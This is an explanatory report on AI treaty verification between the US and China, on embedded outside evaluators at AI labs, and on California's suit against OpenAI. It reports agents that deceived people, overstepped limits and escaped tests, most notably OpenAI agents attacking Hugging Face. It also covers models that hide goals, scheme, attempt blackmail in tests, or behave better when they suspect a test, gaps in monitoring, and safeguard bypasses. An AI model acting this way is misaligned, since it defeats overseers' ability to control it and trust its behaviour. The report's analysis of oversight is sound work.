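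The third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced conflicting signals. Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. The next day, back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

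Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but his wording leaves the scope unclear. In one sentence, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The second phrase would leave out most strikes. VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks.

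China's calls for international cooperation on AI safety are hard to trust. Xi's government makes them regularly and wants to build new institutions for governing AI, in which it would have more influence, but it has not offered to limit its own developers or admit inspectors. Its state media treated Amodei's pacing plan as an attempt to hold China back. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the advantage. If the Chinese government believed this, it would have little reason to accept a freeze unless it feared the technology itself.

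The United States has its own reason to hesitate. Chan thinks Trump is willing to talk because he is confident that the country is ahead. But an agreement that froze both countries where they stand would preserve that lead, so China would want something in return. The obvious concession is access to chips, which is what many American officials least want to give.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. That fits ChinaTalk's estimate of six or seven months. Benchmarks may understate the gap, because developers can train for well-known tests. Still, with a gap of this size, the United States could not be sure of staying ahead if it alone stopped for a year or two, as Amodei would like.

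Part of the dispute is over how Chinese companies keep up. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September, three American security agencies made a similar accusation against six companies. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation in talks as a standard technique. American companies do routinely distil their own models, but using fake accounts to distil a competitor's model breaks that competitor's terms.

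Anthropic warned in May that distillation, loopholes in export controls and rented computers abroad could together cut the gap to a few months, according to a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai. Anthropic was arguing for tighter controls, which would benefit it. But if a company can get most of a rival model's abilities by training on its answers, a treaty limiting large training runs would restrain the leader more than the follower.

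### How inspectors would check a limit on compute

Suppose the two countries agreed that nobody could use more than 10^26 operations to train a model without permission. California's frontier law begins to apply at the same threshold.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might use 40% of that capacity. At that rate, one chip would need about 2.9 million days to reach the limit. A developer who wanted to finish in 90 days would need about 32,000 chips. The chips and their cooling would draw around 45 megawatts, as much electricity as more than 30,000 American homes. Newer chips are faster, so a developer would need fewer of them.

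An operation of this size is difficult to hide completely. Satellite images can show the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, but not what the chips are doing. A data centre carrying out a forbidden training run looks much like one carrying out a permitted run or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need to take several further steps.

**Counting the chips.** A handful of factories, mostly in Taiwan, make nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only one company, based in the Netherlands, supplies. Inspectors could compare the factories' output with sales records and then with the chips they find in data centres. The count would have to be very accurate. If a country had 5 million chips and the inspectors missed 1% of them, those 50,000 could complete the forbidden training run in 58 days. Inspectors would also need access to China's own chip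 factories, which American sales records don't cover.

A trusted computer can set a limit on how far away a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key to prove its identity. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between them takes at least 26 milliseconds. If a computer in Singapore receives the reply within 5 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip must be within 500 kilometres. Someone can make a chip appear further away by delaying the reply, but cannot easily make it appear closer. The method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it on another machine, or keeps the chip offline. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that could help customers locate their chips.

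Inspectors don't have to examine every server at a data centre. If 1% of the servers were secretly working on a forbidden run, checking 300 at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But inspectors must be able to tell what a server is doing, and the owner must not be able to stop the work when they arrive. Yearly inspections with a week's notice would reveal very little.

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for rivals to check each other's AI training. Chips would regularly record fingerprints of the model they were training, and the developer would later give inspectors a record of the run. The inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen stretches on their own computers and see whether the results matched the fingerprints. The developer couldn't invent a harmless history afterwards, because it wouldn't match the fingerprints. However, repeating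 a stretch requires the developer's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets, so two rival countries would have to build a computer that both trusted and neither could use to spy.

Chips could be designed to refuse to work in large groups without a valid permit, which would leave inspectors with less to watch. But a chip's owner has physical access to it and may have a government's resources to break the protection. The owner would also worry about who else could switch it off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain supposed "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, which had no such switch. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Given that concern, Beijing would probably not welcome an American chip that did have a switch. A jointly designed chip might help, but would take longer.

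A frontier training run needs many engineers, electricians and managers, and any of them could report it. Whistleblowers can also reveal research that uses too little electricity to be noticed. The Paris Call usefully promises confidential channels for reporting, but neither the United States nor China signed it. A Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret project could go to prison for it. Spies and intercepted messages could supply some of the missing information, though a government may be unable to show its evidence without exposing the source.

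### What works now and what needs years

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, is one of the most detailed assessments of whether states could check each other's compliance. It concludes that they could eventually combine six largely independent methods: security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, and three methods that rely on people. A state that cheated would have to defeat several of these at once. But the paper found that developers had not yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies.

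| Task | What states could do today | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Find large data centres | Use satellites and power records | Reliable ways to find small or disguised sites |
| Count and locate chips | Check sales records, serial numbers and reply times | A full record of older chips and of chips made in secret |
| See what chips are doing | Send in inspectors with intrusive access | A method that protects secrets and resists a government's hackers |
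| Make chips enforce limits | Restrict some functions in new designs | Strong protection against tampering, and time to replace old chips |

An agreement would depend largely on how much intrusion the countries would tolerate. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would require owners to move any group of more than about 16 H100-class chips to a declared site, where inspectors could monitor it. The plan needs few new inventions, and governments could begin it with existing technology if they were frightened enough. But a government that only wanted to slow down a little would probably refuse to let a rival into so many of its buildings.

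Verification methods that expose fewer secrets would take longer to put in place. A chip security feature that engineers began designing today might take two or three years to reach customers, and older chips would stay in use for years after that. Without such features, inspectors would have to rely on access to buildings and staff. This makes it less likely that a year or two of pacing could begin soon with Chinese participation, as Amodei hopes, unless Beijing first accepted inspections that it has never publicly offered.

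### Better algorithms shrink the target

A limit on compute also weakens over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that takes 32,000 chips today would take 4,000 in two years and 500 in four. Those 500 chips would draw less than a megawatt and could fit in an ordinary-looking building.

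Algorithmic progress may be slower than measured for a small secret project. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured gain came from methods that help most at large scale. A project with 500 chips would then benefit less than the average suggests. But AI now does a growing share of the research, which could speed up the discovery of new methods.

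The countries could lower the treaty's compute limit every year, but it would then cover more and more ordinary research, and there would be more places to inspect. They could instead restrict research into better algorithms, but that is much harder to check, because an algorithm fits on a memory stick and a researcher can think of one anywhere. Compute limits therefore provide a delay, perhaps of several years, which the countries would need to use to make the models safer.

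### Chip export controls as a test

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which makes export controls the largest existing attempt to keep track of computing power. The controls have had an effect, since Chinese developers have repeatedly complained of shortages, but many chips have still got through. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in the previous year, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If they were all H100s working together, 140,000 chips could complete the forbidden run in three weeks.

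The width of that range matters as much as the middle figure. American companies designed the chips and American officials regulated their export, yet nobody outside the smuggling networks knew the total to within a factor of ten. For a long time the Commerce Department had only one export-control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australia.

The Megaspeed case shows why tracking chips by sales records is difficult. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business, bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips for data centres in the region. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get round the controls. Nvidia said its own inquiry gave it no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips. The allegation remains unproven, but scrutiny of alleged chip smuggling was still causing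 tension around the Shenzhen summit a year later.

Even if every Megaspeed chip stayed where it should, Chinese companies could rent the chips over the internet, which the rules largely allowed. An inspector who found all the chips in Malaysia would therefore not have known whether Chinese companies were using them. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tried to close this gap. Companies now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although firms headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

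American prosecutors alleged in March 2026 that people linked to the server maker Super Micro had diverted servers to China and put non-working dummies in a warehouse to fool auditors. If that is true, treaty inspectors could not rely on counting servers either. They would have to confirm each chip's identity by sending it a query and checking the response.

Export controls are an imperfect guide to how a treaty would work. China never agreed to them and has no duty to help enforce them. Under a treaty, both countries would have declared their chips and promised to admit inspectors, so an undeclared data centre would itself be a violation, which would make cheating easier to prove. But enforcing export controls mainly means catching private smugglers, whereas a government that broke a treaty could order its factories, police and power companies to help conceal it.

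The controls may also be making a future treaty harder to verify, because each Chinese chip that replaces an American one means one fewer chip in American sales records. Bessent says that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it may buy under licence, as it tries to develop its own. He thinks the Chinese chips are probably many years behind. The new rule also added to the friction between the two governments. Beijing threatened countermeasures two days before the Shenzhen meeting, but the summit went ahead.

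### Why missile inspections worked and germ-weapon rules did not

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 by 1991. Each country declared its missiles, and the other sent inspectors to count them and watch their destruction. For 13 years, inspectors from each country also lived beside a missile factory in the other and checked what left it. At the Soviet factory, in Votkinsk, they could X-ray missile canisters, because a missile the treaty allowed looked much like one it banned.

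The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets.

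Missiles were large, countable and useless for anything else, and hiding a few would not have changed the balance of power much. But a fermenter can make vaccines one month and anthrax the next, and even a small amount of anthrax matters. Germ-weapons inspectors would also have had to enter thousands of civilian laboratories, whose owners had secrets to protect.

Inspectors can find and count big data centres, as they can missiles. The work inside is harder to check, as with a fermenter, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or predict the weather. So a treaty limiting the number of chips at each site would be easier to check than one banning research that leads towards superintelligence. But even chip limits would become harder to check as algorithms improved, because a hidden project would need fewer chips.

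The missile treaty's factory inspections ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. But the treaty had removed thousands of weapons by then. Soviet leaders had refused inspections on their territory for decades before Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them, so China's silence about inspections today doesn't prove that it would always refuse.

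### What would settle the question

A trial inspection would provide better evidence than more argument, and there is a good precedent for one. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but the United States held off ratifying it, partly because it doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring their own instruments to one of its test sites and measure an explosion. The treaty came into force two years later, with stronger provisions for verification.

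Each country could offer one data centre, with perhaps 10,000 chips, to test whether inspections work. The host would run ordinary jobs and, on some secretly chosen days, a harmless copy of a forbidden training run. Visiting inspectors would report on which days they thought the copy had run. Both sides could then see how many runs the inspectors had caught, how often they had raised a false alarm, and whether they had learned anything valuable about the host's models. If they caught 19 runs out of 20 without learning any secrets, it would be hard to argue that nobody can check what a data centre is doing. If they did no better than guessing, a treaty would have to rely on limiting the number of chips.

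The trial would not show whether inspectors could find an undeclared data centre. The United States could start on this problem without China by choosing 1,000 exported chips at random from Nvidia's records and trying to locate each one. Finding 990 would suggest that about 1% were missing. If it found only 800, that would mean even the country with the best records could not count chips accurately, and supporters of a treaty would need another method.

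Neither exercise would make the two governments want a limit. The first sign that they did would be a published text for the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A text that only repeated the need for human control would change little, but one that let each country's experts into just one of the other's data centres would go further than anything either has accepted so far.

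## Whether outside evaluators see enough and can stop anything

Outside evaluators worked inside several leading American AI companies in 2026, although no treaty inspector has ever entered an AI company's data centre. The evaluators learned things the public could not have found out, some of them alarming. It is hard to find a case where a company held back a model because of these findings.

### A risk report on four companies

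In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' written reasoning and see private information, such as how the companies used the models in their own work. METR published the result in May as its first Frontier Risk Report, which its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises.

The report is about "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected tougher rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

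The evidence of motive came mostly from agents cheating on hard tasks. They routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish these tasks, or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain lasting power.

METR first wrote each company a private report. The company then chose which of its non-public evidence could appear in the public version but, according to METR, had no editorial control. A company could therefore weaken the published case for a conclusion by withholding evidence, but it could not change the conclusion.

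Less than two months after METR's report came out, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. This was close to the rogue deployment METR had warned about, but not quite one, because the agents were running in a test that OpenAI had started. The report had not required any company to change how it ran such tests.

### What the embedded evaluators may see and publish

NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that on 12 September Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised them "employee-like access".

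As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over whole reports. Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November.

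The table compares them. The Anthropic details come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and the OpenAI details come mainly from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements.

| Evaluator | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff, with access like that of Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto. It can make narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
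| **METR at OpenAI** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model and records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months, and staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
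| **Transluce at OpenAI** | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, documents and researchers | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Anthropic gives METR its most generous terms. Newer evaluators start at a lower tier, where they investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at that tier.

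An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement restricts what Apollo can publish from conversations. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a team ignored an alarm, Apollo can publish this only if it finds independent proof or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said. Apollo must also tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an engineer OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, which makes that engineer even less likely to be heard.

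### Whether the companies kept their promises

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she asks readers to imagine being an employee who could discuss work only with approved colleagues. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR proposed. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

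OpenAI had also fired three safety researchers in October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor.

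The companies have secrets worth protecting. They worry that evaluators will take valuable methods to a rival, and a stolen method could also help a less careful developer. Thieves also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI says the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, but it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

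Those are good reasons to keep model architecture off limits, as Anthropic does. They are weaker reasons for OpenAI to approve which employees an assessor may talk to, since it could redact the secrets afterwards. OpenAI's arrangements are useful research projects with capable partners, but they fall well short of what Altman promised. Anthropic's agreement with METR is close to what Amodei promised.

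### What the public does not get to see

In November, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate took about 11 weeks of work with internal data and staff. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Outsiders could not have found that by testing released models, because much of the evidence came from models Anthropic had not released.

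Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster.

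He may be right about the roadmap. A government evaluator with security clearance could solve part of the problem by checking METR's evidence without publishing it. For now, the public has to trust METR's judgment.

METR and Redwood Research also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents during a three-week pilot last summer. OpenAI was already expanding the system at the time, and in October it said it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also says it has since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the patches, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that could not disclose what OpenAI had removed. Still, OpenAI says it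 fixed the flaws without a legal order, which is a point in favour of voluntary access.

### When a model recognises the test

Even an evaluator with full access needs the model to behave naturally. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with help from Apollo and Britain's AISI. The model showed signs of suspecting it was being tested in about 13% of the automated tests, according to G4Media's *„Cred că mă testați”*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's report. By 2026, OpenAI's Astra recognized tests about half the time. These figures come from different tests, so they don't reliably show how fast this ability is growing.

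Suppose a model breaks its rules in 2% of real tasks but follows them whenever it suspects a test. Evaluators will measure a rate of about 1.7% if it suspects 13% of tests, and 1% if it suspects half. They could correct for this if the suspicion were random. But a model is more likely to suspect a test when a scenario looks contrived, as scenarios about blackmail or escape often do. It could pass nearly all the tests for the worst behaviour while failing some of the ordinary ones.

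In 2025, Anthropic partly checked whether Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognized a test by suppressing the signals inside the model that seemed to represent that awareness. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that the ordinary tests had made it look better behaved than it was. Only someone with access to the model's internals can run this check.

Another experiment from 2025 shows more directly why access matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth team failed; it could only send the model questions, as a customer would. The sample was small, with four teams and one model, but the result supports evaluators' demand for more access than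 customers get.

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI complained in July 2025 that many tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes one test in which Anthropic's researchers kept closing off a model's other options until it tried blackmail. The researchers defended this as a way to find out what a model can do. That is reasonable, but the test provides little evidence of how often the model would try blackmail in actual use.

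Testing many agents together is harder still. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a single model to a group of agents adds sources of variation. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents, so a test of one agent might have missed it.

### Too little time and too few people

METR complained in April 2025 that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. The Financial Times reported the same month that some testers were given only days, though they had been able to spend six months on GPT-4. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in January that evaluators often still had limited access, information and time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without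 specifying what that means.

Investigations after an incident can be rushed too. OpenAI first offered METR and Redwood two days on site to study the Hugging Face attack. The researchers eventually spent six days there over three trips, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after they had pointed out gaps.

Money is becoming less of a problem for METR, which raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). But it still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, says it has struggled to hire enough researchers, as Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports. Six companies have promised to hire an auditor under the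 White House Accord, and assigning six people to each would take 36 people, most of METR's staff.

Evaluators also disagree with the usual practice of testing a model just before its release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm". The break-ins of 2026 support his view. METR now prefers to assess a whole company, including the models it uses internally, at regular intervals, and the embedded arrangements make that easier. Transluce's agreement is therefore frustrating, because it keeps results about internal-only models from the public.

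### What the government institutes can do

AISI is probably the best-equipped government tester. By 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It is part of a government department and has no statutory power to demand a model or block a release, so it depends on companies to cooperate.

AISI's findings can still lead to better safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes how AISI tried to get past the protections against biological misuse on two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second. The developer had made an attack much harder, but AISI succeeded both times.

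Its American counterpart, CAISI, began with much less funding. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in 2024. Fist and Khan recommend $84 million a year, which would bring its funding roughly level with AISI's. CAISI also tests models under voluntary agreements.

The two institutes published their first joint test in November 2024, on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that people could trick the model into giving answers it should have refused, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. Anthropic had given them the model before its release, but customers had been using it for about four weeks by the time the results appeared.

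CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, has far more power, as its June order to Anthropic showed. Forlini (2026) reported that only participating companies know the details of the administration's voluntary testing framework. According to CSO Online (2026), OpenAI proposed in June that CAISI's tests become compulsory for the most capable models, but that regulators not decide whether a company may release them. This would give CAISI better information without changing who makes the final decision.

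### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Companies have chosen and paid their own financial auditors for decades, so there is plenty of evidence on how well that works. The best-known failure is Arthur Andersen, which in 2000 earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for Enron. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from doing most kinds of consulting for the companies they audit and set up a board to inspect auditors.

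The inspectors still found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. They pick risky audits, so the average audit is probably better, and a weak audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong.

Fees only partly explain how auditors behave. Mark DeFond and two colleagues (2002) found that American auditors who were paid large consulting fees were no less likely to warn that a client might fail. They suggested that auditors also fear lawsuits and a damaged reputation. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Those subject to American inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and to report weaknesses in its controls, than those in countries that kept American inspectors out.

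In the pollution trial in Gujarat, rechecking auditors' work helped make them more honest. Nobody regularly rechecks the work of AI evaluators. California has just created a state register of AI auditors, which could eventually help.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture resembles the one that Congress banned for financial auditors. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. (Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic is not paying Accenture $1 billion, as The American Conservative reported.) A letter signed by more than 200 researchers sets minimum conditions for embedded evaluation, including that evaluators have no other significant business with the company. Anthropic itself says that funding for evaluations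 should eventually come from a common fund or the government.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free use of their models, and it depends on them for access. METR and Redwood admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced how they wrote and redacted the Hugging Face report, though they stand by its findings. An evaluator with a legal right of entry would not have had to worry about being invited back.

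The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has that right. Nuclear operators pay most of its budget through compulsory fees, and they can't choose their inspectors. It has still been too lenient. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year, because they suspected cracks around the reactor's lid. The operator wanted more time, and the commission let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving a lining about three-eighths of an inch thick. The commission's inspector general concluded that the commission had allowed the delay largely to limit the operator's costs.

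The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had inspectors on site and a regulator that could close it, which is more than any AI evaluator has. The regulator still let the plant keep running because a shutdown had a definite cost and the danger was uncertain. An agency deciding whether to halt a frontier model would face the same pressure, with much more money at stake.

### Has an outside finding ever stopped a model?

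The clearest case of an evaluator objecting to a release comes from Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4. Apollo tested an early version, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against releasing it or even using it internally. Anthropic released a later version and said it had largely fixed the fault behind much of this behaviour. Not releasing the early version was consistent with Apollo's advice, but Anthropic might have fixed the fault without that advice, and it is unclear whether the release was delayed at all.

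The withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 is the clearest case of a shutdown. It seems to have followed an unpublished finding from outside the company, a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. But the power to act on that finding belonged to the Commerce Department. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 that month also followed a government request.

Where an evaluator had no government behind it, the results were milder:

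- **Astra.** OpenAI released it despite its testers' doubts.
- **Claude Opus 4.6.** METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument that the risk from automated research was low. METR expected Anthropic to revise its report, but the model stayed in use.
- **Anthropic's faster progress.** Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's pretraining delay became public after METR's report, but the October share filing had already mentioned one, and Amodei has not credited METR with the decision.

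So there is no clear public case of an independent evaluator stopping a release without the government's help. The public record may understate evaluators' influence, though. OpenAI says that outside tests have helped shape its release decisions, and if a company quietly fixes a fault after a private warning, it will seem to have released its model on schedule.

A public record of release dates and test findings would help show whether voluntary evaluation works. For each major model, the developer could deposit its planned release date with a third party before testing began, and the evaluator could deposit its findings before the developer decided whether to release. Both would publish these a few months later, with any real secrets removed. If evaluators objected to 5 of the next 20 models and developers delayed or repaired 4 of them, voluntary evaluation would look fairly strong. If developers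 released all 5 unchanged, it would be hard to argue that evaluators don't need legal powers.

The record wouldn't show what evaluators had missed. To measure that, a developer could plant known faults in some of its test models and monitoring records, as Marks and colleagues did with their hidden goal, and see how many the embedded evaluators found. It could give one team access to Slack and any willing employee, and give another only approved documents and staff. If both teams found the same faults, OpenAI's restrictions would be easier to defend. The first real evidence should come sooner, from Apollo's two reports on OpenAI, which will have to list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

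## Whether the threat of lawsuits changes what developers do

A judge can order a developer to change how it tests its models, which the evaluators inside the companies cannot do. But supporters of liability mostly hope no order will be needed, because a company that expects to pay for harm should take more care beforehand. There is some evidence that this happens with chatbots that talk to children, but very little for the dangers that worry people most.

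### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

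The state makes two legal claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California says OpenAI misled people by assuring them that its tests were securely isolated and well monitored. It also says OpenAI's agents entered other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers many people. The state argues that the potential harm to internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

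Neither claim depends on whether AI is a product, and the state doesn't have to prove how much money any particular victim lost. Both issues would be obstacles for a private victim who sued, such as the timber merchant whose records an agent deleted. The claims also cover models that OpenAI was only testing, which product liability generally doesn't cover.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had worked openly to understand and fix it. Other developers' failures wouldn't excuse OpenAI if it misled the public, though California could have sued them too. No court has ruled on the claims.

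The state wants $2,500 for each violation from each of the two OpenAI organisations it names. If a judge counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. But a judge could count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeal court approved $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, by counting about 240,000 misleading communications at $1,250 each.

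An injunction could matter more than the penalties. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had promised better-isolated tests and faster intervention before the suit. The suit therefore can't have caused those promises, though fear of one may have contributed.

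The suit could also make OpenAI disclose more information. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Now that it has sued, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal. OpenAI's outside assessors do not have these powers.

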